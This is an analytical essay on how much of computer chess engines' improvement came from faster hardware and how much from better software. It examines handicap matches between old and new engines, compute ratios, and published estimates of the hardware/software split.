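The two Rybka matches come from SSDF's testing, and Blass cited them in *Hardware vs Software*, the 2008 argument with Hyatt. The rivals had four times as many cores at twice the clock speed, a nominal advantage of 8 to 1. Parallel search would lose some of that, but the newer chip also did more work per clock cycle. Over 79 games, the margin of error is about 60 Elo either way, which is less than Hyatt's figure of 75 Elo for one doubling of hardware speed. The scores are therefore good evidence that Rybka's better software roughly offset its rivals' faster hardware.

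Hyatt called the comparison amateurish, since there had also been better and worse programs in 1995. The criticism is fair if the matches are considered alone, because Shredder and Zappa were recent programs and a gap between contemporaries doesn't show progress. Blass had partly anticipated this by noting that both were clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor engine of 2005. If Rybka 3 could give them such odds, it could give Fruit more, and he concluded that three years of software improvement had been worth over 10 to 1. He didn't think hardware had become ten times faster in the same period.

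CRoberson had cited another SSDF result in the same thread, in which an early test version of Rybka was rated 2775 on a 450 MHz AMD processor. The top engine on SSDF's list at the end of 2001 was rated 2709 on a processor with nearly three times the clock speed.

### Komodo on a phone

Silver (2014, *Komodo 8*) heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved in the past decade only because of hardware. He then set up a match between Komodo 8, running on a 2013 smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 engine that could use all four cores of his desktop. The phone was about 50 times slower than the desktop, measured by how long Komodo took on each to reach 20 plies from the starting position.

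Each engine played both sides of three openings, with 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. Komodo won four games and drew two. The phone version was designed for analysis, so Silver had to enter Shredder's moves by hand and tell Komodo when to reply. This limited the match to six games and meant he controlled Komodo's thinking time.

The score implies a lead of 280 Elo, but six games are too few to make that estimate reliable. If two equal engines drew a third of their games, one of them would do this well against the other about once in 26 matches, so Komodo was probably the stronger side despite the handicap.

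Readers disputed the factor of 50. One said that desktop processors were only 8 to 10 times faster than phones on general benchmarks. Another had measured a factor of 41 on his own devices by timing a chess search, which is the more relevant test. Silver measured how much Komodo gained from the desktop, but the engine using the desktop was Shredder, a 2006 program that might have gained less from a processor released years later, as two readers pointed out. ChessBase, which published the article, was selling Komodo 8 on the same page.

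One reader suggested a better design: run both engines on the same computer and give one 50 times as much thinking time as the other. This would have allowed many more games and made the phone unnecessary, though Shredder would still have been running on hardware newer than itself.

### The claim about 100 nodes per second

In October 2025 a contributor to *The future of computer chess* posted a passage saying that modern Stockfish becomes superhuman at around 100 nodes a second, perhaps the speed of a 286 computer. The passage was the last paragraph of a longer account by a player who calls himself EvilNalu. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) includes the full account, which shows that he tested neither a 286 nor an engine at 100 nodes a second.

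EvilNalu used the slowest computer he owned that could run Stockfish 17.1, a Raspberry Pi Zero W, on which it searched 2,200 nodes a second. He chose Fritz as the opponent because its strength against humans was known: the version he used had drawn a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. He ran it on a desktop core at close to its reported speed in that match and counted its play as 2800-level. Stockfish beat Fritz easily in a few long games, so he underclocked the Pi until Stockfish searched about 1,600 nodes a second, and decided to reduce its thinking time as well.

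Fritz's old interface didn't allow unequal times, so he replaced Fritz with Stockfish 1.0, which had beaten it by about 50 Elo in a 100-game blitz match, and rated the new opponent 2850. Stockfish 1.0 had 90 minutes a game plus 60 seconds a move. Stockfish 17.1 first had 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, a thirtieth as much. At 1,600 nodes a second, this was equivalent to searching about 50 nodes a second for the full time. Stockfish 17.1 lost by 100 Elo, which gave it a rating of about 2750. With its time doubled to simulate roughly 100 nodes a second, it won by about 70 Elo, for a rating of around 2900.

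Stockfish 1.0 searched 1.8 million nodes a second and had 15 times as long as Stockfish 17.1 in the second match, so it examined about 17,000 nodes for each one the newer engine examined. Allowing for the extra work Stockfish 17.1 does at each node, the compute ratio would be several thousand. This ratio isn't comparable with Christiano's 50, because Stockfish 1.0 was running on hardware far newer than itself, at a budget where extra time adds little, and the newer engine used a trained network.

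The claim is less certain when applied to humans. Each match has a margin of error of about 60 Elo, and the two steps that link Stockfish 1.0 to Kramnik add more uncertainty. Larry Kaufman has also argued, from studies of how accurately people play, that a 2700 rating today represents about the same strength as 2800 did twenty years ago. If he is right, EvilNalu's 2900 would be closer to 2800 on today's scale, about level with the best players. The threshold might then be 200 nodes a second instead of 100, but both speeds are extremely slow, so the basic finding still holds.

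It also contradicts some confident predictions. In 2020 Hyatt wrote in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* that an engine searching 2,000 nodes a second wouldn't beat a grandmaster and might not beat a master. He argued that heavy pruning leaves holes that only a deep search can get around. Another forum member predicted that Stockfish would never reach grandmaster level at 100 nodes a second, because search tricks can't help with only a few thousand nodes per move. At the simulated 100 nodes a second, Stockfish 17.1 had about 16,000 nodes per move. EvilNalu did see some of the weakness they expected. In the first match Stockfish 17.1 usually got good positions but often failed to win them, and when short of time it missed tactics only two to four moves deep.

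### Older evidence and older machines

The Macintosh matches in the table give some independent support. In *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?*, Petersen (2025) recalled running Stockfish 12 and 13 during the pandemic on an emulated machine with a Motorola 68k processor. He slowed them to 300 to 500 nodes a second in the middlegame and played them against strong dedicated computers in games lasting an hour or two. In the one position he logged, Stockfish 12 searched 69,599 nodes in 176 seconds and reached depth 14.

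His rating program gave Stockfish 12 a rating of 2867 after it scored 41.5 out of 42. Kaufman replied that a 99% score implies a lead of about 800 Elo under the ordinary formula, so the true rating could be as high as 3150. Stockfish 13 was rated only 2608 against the other computer. As Kaufman said, neither opponent was strong enough for the test. He recommended one with an SSDF rating of about 2700, and EvilNalu's matches a few months later came close to what he wanted.

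EvilNalu's estimates for old computers are much less well supported than the match results. He had read that Stockfish 6 ran at about 1,000 nodes a second on a 386. Version 17.1 ran at 35% of version 6's speed on his own machines, so he estimated that it would reach 350 on a 386, which he thought was enough to play above 3000. He guessed that a 286 might reach 100. But he measured the 35% on modern processors with vector instructions, which a 386 lacks. His Pi, which has a far simpler chip, searched only 1,600 nodes a second at 600 MHz. A 33 MHz processor that did as much per clock cycle would search 88, and a 386 does less per cycle. Even with enough memory, Stockfish 17.1 would probably play below the level of top humans on a 386, and it certainly would on a 286.

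When Stockfish 18 came out, its developers claimed that the engine was stronger than any human "even when running on older or low-end hardware". The claim is true of old phones and the Raspberry Pi. How much further back it holds depends on properties of old machines that slowing down a modern computer doesn't reproduce.

### What slowing an engine leaves out

Even the basic speed of Stockfish on old machines is uncertain. Forum members have reported these figures, some from estimates and some from real computers:

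| Machine | Stockfish version | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz | 11 | 1,000 |
| 486, 33 MHz | 11 | 2,000 |
| 486DX4, 75 MHz | 6 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 8 | 6,200 |
| Pentium, 133 MHz, cache disabled | 7 | 6,000 |
| Pentium, 150 MHz | 9 | 5,626 |

The figures conflict. A 486 at 75 MHz should be much faster than one at 33 MHz, but *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (2023) reports half the speed on a real 75 MHz machine with 12 MB of memory. The 150 MHz Pentium is also slower than the 75 MHz one. Different versions and compilers account for some of this. An error of a factor of two or three in node speed causes an equal error in any compute ratio based on it, including Christiano's 50.

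Clock speed is an unreliable guide to engine speed, partly because of the cache, a small fast memory next to the processor. If speed rose in proportion to the clock, the 133 MHz Pentium in the table would search about 11,000 nodes a second. With its cache off, it searched 6,000. Its owner compared this to the speed of a 66 MHz 486 in *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*. When an experimenter imitates a slower computer by giving a modern one less thinking time, the engine still has the modern cache and full-speed access to memory.

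Word size also matters, because Stockfish's bitboards require extra instructions on a 386 or 486. Programs of the period that didn't use bitboards avoided this overhead. Steve Maughan remembered in the same thread that M-Chess and Rex Chess both searched about 1,000 nodes a second on his 16 MHz 386SX in 1991. Stockfish supposedly reaches that speed on a 386 with twice the clock rate.

Some engines need more memory than old computers had. A participant in the discussion *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* said that typical 486 computers had 4 to 8 MB, which is far less than the 20 MB of the first NNUE network. Zenmastur (2020) pointed out in the same discussion that better machines existed. He had been buying 16 MB memory kits for his employer's workstations in the early 1990s, and thought his own 486 could have had 64 MB. Rasmus Althoff reported in *Proposal*, a discussion of a rating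 list for the Raspberry Pi, that the later Stockfish 16 takes 111 MB even with a transposition table of only 16 MB.

The 6502, an 8-bit processor used in many chess computers of the 1980s, can address only 64 KB directly and has three 8-bit registers and no multiply instruction. One forum member claimed that Stockfish 12 would easily beat the old dedicated computers on this chip, because it already played at a 2400 rating with a one-ply search of under 1,000 nodes. Others replied that the program wouldn't fit in memory and would run too slowly to search that many nodes. Slowing a desktop PC to the speed of a 6502 therefore doesn't show how Stockfish would play on one, because the PC keeps its larger memory and instruction set.

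All these omissions favor the new engine and make R at the old level too high. The lack of tuning for small searches has the opposite effect. Kaufman (2020), in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, gave the clearest evidence of this. Stockfish 11 was stronger than Komodo at normal speeds, but the two were equal when he gave each about 15 milliseconds a move on one thread, which let them search between 11 and 12 plies. Below about ten plies, Komodo was stronger. Kaufman was Komodo's co-author and described these as quick tests, but they are a good reason to follow Christiano's advice and use whichever engine plays best with very little computation. The factor of 50 for Stockfish 8 might have been larger with a different modern engine.

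### Engines written for tight limits

Christiano really wanted a modern program written for the old machine. In *The future of computer chess*, Thorsten Czub demanded the same of today's programmers. He suggested they target the Mephisto Nigel Short, Schröder's 8-bit computer, which has a 5 MHz processor, 64 KB of permanent storage for the program, 8 KB of working memory and an SSDF rating of 1950. Czub said that if a modern idea couldn't fit into that machine, it might be hardware progress rather than software progress.

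Blass guessed that current knowledge would add at least 200 Elo on the same hardware, but he thought nobody would do the work without being paid. If he is right about the gain, it could be used to calculate R at a much older level than Fritz's, once someone measured how much Elo the Nigel Short gains from a doubling of speed.

Competitions with size limits have come closer to producing such programs. In November 2024, FIDE (the International Chess Federation) and Google announced the Efficient Chess AI Challenge on Kaggle, a site for programming contests. It had a prize fund of $50,000 and a deadline of 11 February 2025. The organisers wanted entrants to write engines that played well with little computing power and memory.

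Entrants discussed the contest's rules in the thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope, 2024). Each program was limited to 64 KB, 5 MB of memory and one processor core. Contributors disagreed about whether the time limit was about 10 seconds per move or about 10 seconds for the whole game with a small delay per move. Richard Delorme understood the 64 KB limit to apply to the compressed source code, and the 5 MB not to include Kaggle's own software. The memory limit was about what a typical 486 had, but the processor was thousands of times faster.

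H. G. Muller expected only conventional engines with hand-written evaluations to have a chance. He then dismissed the challenge as no real contest, because the old version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation could fit within the limits once someone compressed its source.

In his first prediction, he underestimated how far a neural network can shrink. Minifish, an engine with an NNUE evaluation, compresses to less than 64 KB. Roman Zhukov recommended it in *The future of computer chess* and appears to present it as the winner of the Kaggle challenge. The entries played only one another, so the contest's ratings don't measure how strong the winner was compared with engines outside the contest.

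In the earlier disagreement over whether NNUE depends on modern memory, Nickolas Reynolds suggested in 2020 that a smaller network, cut down to suit the machine, would probably have been the best evaluation in any era. Minifish supports his argument about size, since a network that fits into 64 KB would have fitted into any 1990s PC. It doesn't show how fast such a network would have run on a Pentium.

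The smallest of these programs, ice4, fits into 4,096 bytes, one-sixteenth of the Nigel Short's storage. Zhukov listed it as the winner of a 4 KB event in TCEC's 28th season and gave its CCRL rating as 3151. When Silver wrote his article in 2014, CCRL rated Shredder 9, a commercial engine that was among the best of about 2005, at 2725 on one core. The list's scale may have shifted a little since then, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 400 Elo, so ice4 plays far better than Shredder 9 did on the same kind of computer.

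So a strong engine can be a small program, but the 4,096 bytes cover only the program file. A CCRL tester gives ice4 a transposition table of the same size as other single-core engines get, and runs it at CCRL's usual pace on a fast processor, where it can search many millions of nodes per move. On Czub's target machine, ice4 would have 8 KB for all its working data and a tiny fraction of the speed, so its 3151 rating is no guide to how well it would play there.

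Althoff proposed a stricter test on microcontrollers, the simple chips used in modern dedicated chess computers. These chips have no operating system and can't run engines that communicate through the standard interface, so someone would have to adapt each program by hand. Estimates of R at the old level will rest on programs that can run at old speeds but weren't designed for them, until programmers either adapt engines to microcontrollers or write one for a real 486 or Pentium and play it against the engines of the time.

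## Old engines on modern hardware

CCRL's testers regularly run old engines on modern machines, at the same scaled pace as new ones. In the thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, forum member fierz cited CCRL ratings of 3246 for Stockfish 7 and 2608 for Ruffian 1.0.5, which was then 14 years old and had once been near the top. This 638 Elo gap was measured at equal speed, so it doesn't give the compute ratio R. Finding R requires giving Ruffian more and more time until it scores evenly against Stockfish, and few people have tried this with any old engine. The games can take days, and many old programs don't work with modern testing tools.

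### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes how Hippke set out in July 2021 to run the missing half of Christiano's experiment. Both he and Christiano favoured Fritz as the old engine, but versions before Fritz 7 (2001) used a proprietary interface, and Hippke found no converter. Pohl suggested Rebel 6, a strong engine from the mid-1990s whose author, Schröder, had converted it to the standard interface. Rebel still ran through an adaptor, which was so slow that Hippke had to let the engine exceed its time limit by up to a second.

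Rebel lost all 1,000 games of an overnight match. Its SSDF rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was 2415 and Stockfish 13 was rated 3544, and from this gap of 1,129 Elo Hippke expected Rebel to draw one game in 2,199 and lose the rest. The Elo formula predicts more draws than that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(1129/400)) = 1 / 665.5 ≈ 0.0015

A draw is worth half a point, so if all of Rebel's points came from draws, by the formula it would draw about one game in 333. It should then have drawn about three of the 1,000 games, and its chance of drawing none was about 5%. Hippke didn't explain his figure. One draw in 2,199 games would correspond to a gap of about 1,457 Elo.

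He then repeated the match on a rented cloud server that ran 18 games at once. Each engine had one thread and 128 MB of memory, with no opening book or endgame tables. In 1,911 games Rebel won none and drew 18, all with White. Hippke put the gap at 941 Elo, plus or minus 63. At that draw rate the first match should have produced about nine draws, so bad luck doesn't explain its result. The first match may have used faster games, in which the adaptor's delays hurt Rebel more. The margin of 63 may be too small, because without opening books many games could have followed the same moves, so the 18 draws may not be independent.

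Hippke subtracted 941 from a rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13, which put Rebel at 2689 on the modern machine, 274 points above its rating on the Pentium. He treated this as the gain from 200 times as much compute and asked why it was so small. The most likely reason is that Rebel did not have 200 times as much. The time control allowed 2.1 seconds a move, enough for about 3 million nodes at the speed he measured for Stockfish, but he reported 17.5 million. SSDF's tournament games allow about three minutes a move, which is 86 times as long. Don found in 2010 that Rebel ran about 100 times as fast on one core of a modern chip as on the old hardware, so even on a somewhat faster core, Rebel probably had between one and five times as much compute per move as before.

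The 274 points also depend on combining ratings from two lists with different scales. If Hippke had kept his original post's rating of 3544 for Stockfish 13, Rebel's gain would have been 188 points.

We also can't convert the 941 Elo gap into a compute ratio without knowing how much Rebel gains from extra time. If each doubling of time added 100 Elo, Rebel would need about 700 times as much time to catch up. At 70 Elo per doubling it would need 11,000 times as much, and at 50 Elo more than 450,000 times.

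Hippke got a usable ratio by giving Stockfish less time instead. On his laptop, Rebel with 21 seconds a move was about equal to Stockfish 13 with 0.026 seconds, a factor of 800. He didn't say how many games he played, and at 26 milliseconds a move, small delays in the testing software could distort the result. In 21 seconds on the laptop, Rebel could do perhaps ten times the computation it did per move at tournament pace on the Pentium. The factor of 800 therefore estimates R at a level of play somewhat above Rebel's original level and far below Stockfish 13's normal level.

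### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Two versions of Stockfish were much easier to compare. Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to score evenly, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. He varied the time each version had for 40 moves, in games of 30 seconds or less. At Christiano's request, he also compared them by nodes. They scored evenly when Stockfish 3 had 10 million nodes a move and Stockfish 13 had 375,000, a factor of 27, but this test used only ten games.

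He also compared a good desktop processor from each year, an Intel i7-4770K and an AMD 5950X. The newer one ran Stockfish about eight times as fast, so Stockfish 3 on the 2021 desktop would have only a quarter of the speed it needed to match Stockfish 13 on the 2013 desktop.

Hippke found that Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo from eight times the compute, or 63 per doubling. He used this result to attribute 30 to 50% of the rating gap between the two versions to compute. At 63 Elo per doubling, 32 times the compute would add 315 Elo, or less if the gains shrink as compute grows. So even CCRL's 379 Elo, the smaller of the published gaps between the versions, is probably too large for Hippke's fast games.

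He assumed the factor of 32 would also hold in longer games. This is doubtful, because the ratio rose with game length in the Stockfish project's tests of versions 14 and 17. For a slow tournament game, 32 is more likely too low than too high.

### Shredder 6 against Komodo 8

Laskos, in *Some fun with Komodo 8*, compared Komodo 8, a 2014 engine, with Deep Shredder 6, which had led the SSDF list in 2002. Shredder scored 52 out of 100 when both engines searched to depth 10. Over a set of 150 positions, Shredder searched an average of 2,334,303 nodes to reach that depth, while Komodo searched 64,039. Shredder therefore needed about 36 times as many nodes to play about as well as Komodo.

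Laskos rounded this to 40 and estimated that Shredder took twice as long per node, which made the time ratio about 80. In his log of a timed match, however, Komodo searched 370,000 nodes a second and Shredder 309,000, which would make the time ratio about 44.

In that match, with a minute for the game plus 0.15 seconds a move, Shredder drew one game and lost 99. Komodo reached an average depth of 13.3 and Shredder 8.5. If equal depth still meant equal strength, Shredder would have needed another 4.8 plies, and its node count grew by a factor of 2.86 with each ply:

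2.86^4.8 ≈ 155

By this rough extrapolation, R would be about 36 when Komodo searches 64,000 nodes a move and about 150 when it searches 390,000. Equal depth doesn't mean equal strength for every pair of engines, since a 2014 version of Stockfish beat Shredder by the same score while searching to depth 22.7. But the result agrees with the Stockfish tests in which R grew with the compute budget.

### Fruit with a thousand times the thinking time

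Roman Zhukov ran the match that de Man and Whittington argued about in 2025, and reported it in the last post of *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*. Fruit 2.1, released in 2005, had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move. Its opponent, a development version of Stockfish from 29 April 2020, a few months before Stockfish adopted NNUE, had 8 seconds a game plus 0.04 seconds a move. Both engines ran on one core of an Intel i5-760, and the games started from positions four moves in.

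| | Stockfish, April 2020 | Fruit 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 100 games (37 drawn) | 52 | 11 |
| Average time per move | 0.14 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Average nodes per move | 187,000 | 274.6 million |
| Average depth | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| Transposition table | 8 MB | 256 MB |

Stockfish scored 70.5% against Fruit, even though Fruit used 1,100 times as much time, searched almost 1,500 times as many nodes and looked more than two plies deeper. That score is a lead of 151 Elo, though with 100 games the true lead could be anywhere from about 100 to 210.

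Zhukov wanted to know how well Stockfish would play at about 1,000 nodes a second with three minutes a move. He noted that the program Chess 4 had searched about 700 nodes a second on a CDC 6600 supercomputer in 1975.

In *The future of computer chess*, de Man called the result evidence of "absolutely massive" software progress. He first described the opponent as Stockfish 15, which uses NNUE, and later corrected himself. He also wrote that both engines ran on 2020 hardware, but the i5-760 went on sale in 2010.

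A smaller test had a similar outcome. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, the user bnemias reported running Stockfish 6 on a broadband modem with 16 MB of memory, where it searched about 4,200 nodes a second. The 1990s engine MChess, running on a PC, searched about 300,000. Despite searching 71 times as fast, MChess scored only 1.5 out of 14 against Stockfish. That score implies a gap of more than 350 Elo, though the sample is small and a node in one program may involve much more work than in the other.

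### Why more time may not be enough

Christiano concluded in December 2021 that nobody could scale old algorithms up to modern performance. These matches don't prove his conclusion, because none gave an old engine enough time to show where its rating levels off. But there are good reasons to think some old engines would never catch up at any affordable budget.

Old engines gain less and less from extra time, since some weaknesses in an evaluation function can only be corrected by searching many plies deeper. Suppose Shredder misjudges a position and the consequences only appear 20 plies beyond the depth it can reach. If each extra ply multiplies the nodes searched by 2.86, Shredder would need more than a billion times as much computing to reach them. A search that discarded no moves would find them eventually, but pruning can cause errors that extra depth doesn't fix. For example, null-move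 pruning may misjudge a zugzwang position at any depth.

The older engines also can't run on more than one core, as Czub pointed out in *The future of computer chess*, so he thought a fair test should use a single core for both sides. De Man estimated that single-core speed probably rose less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. If the new engine uses all 16 cores of a modern desktop, the old engine's single-core limit alone could raise the compute ratio between them by up to 16-fold.

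Memory limits also hold old programs back. Rebel 6 can't use a transposition table larger than 512 MB. CMCanavessi, in *006*, gave the engines in a tournament 4 GB each, or their own maximum if it was lower. Fruit's 256 MB table was probably too small in Zhukov's match. At about 16 bytes an entry, it held 17 million positions, and Fruit searched 16 times that many nodes on every move. Stockfish's 8 MB table had room for more positions than it searched in a move. But Fruit would probably still have lost with a larger table, since even a sixteenfold cut in table size weakened Stockfish only slightly in the project's own tests. Some programs also stop at a fixed maximum depth because their programmers reserved space for a limited number of plies, and they waste any time left after that.

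An old engine may also manage long thinking times badly. Fruit didn't have this problem. It used about 93% of its available time, compared with 87% for Stockfish.

The old engine's pruning rules date from when searches were shallower. Hyatt wrote in Laskos's thread that he now used futility pruning in the last six plies, whereas ten years earlier most programmers had used it in the last two or three. An engine from 2002 keeps its old limit however deep it searches, so it may examine many moves that a modern engine would skip.

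New engines adapt better to slow hardware than old engines do to fast hardware. Programmers now test changes in such fast games that, as de Man argued in the thread with the MChess test, they are in effect tuning their engines for tournament games on hardware 100 times slower. Hyatt objected that nobody checks which new ideas should be removed at those speeds, and gave singular extensions (searching a move deeper when it is much better than the alternatives) as an example of a technique that does poorly in very fast games. Blass replied that they work for Stockfish, whose developers only accept changes that help in fast games. A programmer in 1995 couldn't test an engine for hardware 100 times faster, because a Pentium would have needed five hours a move to imitate three minutes of search on such a machine, or 25 days for a game of 60 moves.

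### Limits a programmer could remove

Some of an old engine's limits come from how it evaluates and searches positions, and others come from how the program was packaged. MChess searched only 27,000 nodes a second in DOSBox, an emulator for old PC software, but 300,000 in a virtual machine running Windows XP, though it chose its moves the same way in both. Fritz's interface and the cap on Rebel's table are also packaging limits.

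An old engine's use of only one core is harder to classify. Parallel search is a real improvement in software, but a programmer could add it to Fruit, whose source code is public, without changing the evaluation. Old pruning limits are also hard to classify. Changing one number may fix them, but finding the right number could take thousands of games, and the modified engine would no longer be the 2005 version.

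All these limits inflate the measured adaptation, because they raise R only at the new level. An emulator that made the old engine 11 times slower, as DOSBox did to MChess, would multiply the measured adaptation by 11, and none of that increase would come from progress in chess programming.

The measurement should include a true limit of the algorithm, but such a limit can still make the result misleading. If an old engine levels off 10 Elo below the new level, neither R nor adaptation has a finite value there, even though a small improvement that raised the engine's ceiling by 20 Elo would make both finite.

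### Lower bounds on the compute ratio

If the old engine has *m* times as much compute and still loses, R is greater than *m* at the new engine's level of play in that match, assuming that more compute wouldn't make the old engine weaker. The result doesn't set an upper limit on R. Fruit was 151 Elo behind, so if each doubling of its time added 50 Elo, it would need about eight times as much time as it had, and R would be roughly 9,000. At 30 Elo per doubling, R would be above 35,000. If Fruit had already stopped improving with more time, no amount would be enough.

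These are the ratios and bounds from pairs of old and new engines:

| Old engine | New engine | New engine's budget | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | About 27,000 nodes a move | About 50, from a graph |
| Rebel 6, mid-1990s | Stockfish 13, 2021 | 20,000 nodes a move | About 800 |
| MChess, 1990s | Stockfish 6 | 4,200 nodes a second | More than 71 in nodes |
| Shredder 6, 2002 | Komodo 8, 2014 | 64,000 nodes a move | 36 in nodes, 44 to 80 in time |
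| Fruit 2.1, 2005 | Stockfish, April 2020 | 187,000 nodes a move | More than 1,100 in time |
| Stockfish 3, 2013 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | 30 seconds a game or less | 30 to 35 |

Dividing the bound from the Fruit match by Christiano's factor of 50 does not show that adaptation is at least 20, because adaptation compares R at two levels of play for the same two engines. Here the old engines are ten years apart and the new ones four years apart, so their ratios cover different periods of software progress. The time controls also differ. Christiano seems to have based his estimate on games of about a minute, while Fruit spent nearly three hours on each game.

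The bound also comes from the wrong level of play. Fruit had 157 seconds a move, close to normal tournament pace, on a processor only five years newer than the program, so it was playing only somewhat above its native level. Stockfish was playing far below its own. The bound is therefore closer to a measure of the absolute software improvement since 2005 than to R at Stockfish's full strength.

That makes the two figures hard to reconcile, because the shorter period has by far the larger ratio. R may have grown with the budget, since Fruit searched many more nodes per move than any engine could on a 1995 PC. The factor of 50 may also be too low. Hippke's figure of 800 for Rebel, an engine from about the same time as Fritz, gives some support to both explanations, though it also includes the benefit of Stockfish 13's neural network.

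To measure adaptation for Fruit, someone would first have to slow Stockfish further until the two engines scored evenly with 2005 levels of computation, which would take fairly little computing time. They would then have to keep the same handicap and give Stockfish a normal amount of time. At CCRL's pace of 22.5 seconds a move, a thousandfold handicap would give Fruit more than six hours for each move and about 17 days for a game of 65 moves. Fruit would probably still lose, and a match of 100 games would keep one core busy for over four years.

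## Why published splits between hardware and software disagree

A handicap match gives a compute ratio, which is how many times as much computing the old engine needs to play as well as the new one. Most people who argue about chess progress instead want to know what share of the rise in strength came from hardware and what share came from software. Published estimates of software's share range from about an eighth to 70%.

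Hyatt, posting as bob, published his split in *Final results* (2010). Grace (2013) worked mainly from rating lists in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a line to 31 programs in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) is entirely about the split, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) summarise its result in one sentence of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*.

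| Author | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt | 1995–2010 | Two versions of Crafty on the same machines, plus the old version with less time | Software 360 Elo, hardware about 800 |
| Don | 1995–2010 | Hyatt's interim results, adjusted for the strongest engine of 2010 | Software slightly ahead |
| Grace | About four decades to 2013 | Rating lists and estimates of Elo per doubling | About half each |
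| Hippke | 2013–2021 | Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute, against its gap to Stockfish 13 | Compute 30–50% |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Regression of rating on positions searched per second | Compute explains 88% of the variation |
| Adamczewski | Not stated by Erdil and Besiroglu | Engines compared at a fixed clock speed | Hardware about twice as important |

Published splits disagree partly because they cover different periods. By Hyatt's count, PCs became about 1,000 times faster in 15 years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Hippke's two desktop processors are eight years apart and differ by a factor of eight, which is a doubling every 32 months. Even with identical methods, hardware would get less of the credit in the later period. Differences in method also account for much of the spread.

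### Two answers from one test

Hyatt ran Crafty 10.18, from 1995, and Crafty 23.4, from 2010, on the same machines against the same opponents. Each version played two sets of 30,000 games. The newer version averaged about 2850 and the older one 2490, so he estimated the software gain at 360 Elo.

For the hardware gain he started from node speeds. Crafty 10.18 had searched 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium and could search 30 million on a six-core i7. Because extra cores waste some of their work, he used a rule of thumb from his own measurements:

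speedup = 1 + 0.7 × (cores − 1)

Six cores then do the work of 4.5, so the effective speed is 22.5 million nodes a second, or 1,125 times the Pentium's. He rounded this to 1,024, which is ten doublings. To measure the effect of a doubling, he gave the old version half its normal time and then a quarter, while its opponents kept their full time. It lost 76 Elo at the first step and another 88 at the second. He took 80 as a rough average, which gave 800 Elo for ten doublings.

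So only two of the ten doublings are based on games, and Hyatt extrapolated the rest. He expected each further halving to lower the rating by more than the last. If the drop kept growing by 12 Elo with each halving, ten halvings would lower the rating by 1,300 Elo instead of 800, and software's share would fall from 31% to 22%.

Hyatt suspected that both of his totals were too high. A reader had asked how Crafty could have beaten grandmasters online in 1995 if it was more than 1,100 Elo weaker than in 2010. Hyatt answered that it had done so only in blitz, and that the true gap was probably narrower. He thought the hardware and software parts would shrink in proportion, leaving the ratio at about two to one, but he had no measurement to support this. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, had expected software to account for more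 of the improvement but accepted Hyatt's ratio, at least for Crafty.

Another forum member, rbarreira, pointed out that the original question was about chess programs in general, and that Crafty had lost ground to its rivals. Hyatt agreed that Crafty had been competitive with anything in the mid-1990s, when two versions finished third and fourth in a world microcomputer championship. By 2010 it was about 300 Elo behind Rybka on the rating lists, or perhaps 200 without opening books. Adding this gap raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 Elo, or 41 to 45% of the total.

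Don had already gone further in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, the thread to which Hyatt was responding. He took a gain of 377 Elo from the interim results, added 300 for Rybka 4, and assumed 60 Elo per doubling:

(377 + 300) / 60 ≈ 11.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2,500

Hyatt's estimate of the hardware speedup at that point was a factor of 1,500, so Don concluded that software had contributed more. At 60 Elo per doubling, that speedup adds 633 Elo, which makes software's share 52%. At Hyatt's 80 Elo per doubling, it adds 844 Elo, and software's share falls to 45%.

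Hyatt and Don were each right about one of the two numbers. Hyatt's value for a doubling, 80 Elo, was measured for the 1995 program, whereas Don used a general rule and illustrated it with a recent version of Crafty. But Don was right to choose Rybka as the later engine, because if 1995 Crafty was near the top of its field, its successor in the comparison should be too. Combining Hyatt's 80 Elo with Don's choice of Rybka attributes somewhat less than half of the total gain to software.

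Don and Hyatt also disagreed about which 1995 machine to use for comparison. Don objected that workstations faster than the Pentium were already on sale that year. Hyatt replied that if any machine counted, he could pick a Cray T932 supercomputer, which he considered more powerful than any single-chip PC of 2010, and then there would have been no hardware progress. He preferred the sort of PC that nearly everyone used in each year. That choice is sensible, and close to Christiano's preference for consumer chips, but the size of the hardware gain then depends on which buyers are considered.

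### Which change comes first

Even perfect measurements would leave room for disagreement. Suppose someone rated an old and a new engine on an old and a new machine, and got these invented results:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 2400 | 2800 |
| New software | 2900 | 3500 |

Total progress is 1,100 Elo. If we change the software first, it adds 500 and the hardware then adds 600. If we change the hardware first, it adds 400 and the software then adds 700. Software's share is 45% in one order and 64% in the other. The two orders differ by the interaction, which is how much more the new engine gains from the new machine than the old engine does:

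(3500 − 2900) − (2800 − 2400) = 200

Hyatt changed the hardware first. His 800 Elo for hardware is what the old Crafty gains from a modern machine, and his 360 Elo for software is the new version's lead over the old one on modern machines. To change the software first, he would have needed a fourth rating, for Crafty 23.4 at 1995 speeds, which he didn't measure. He said the test was possible but would require much weaker opponents than he had, and a lot of effort "for absolutely zero return".

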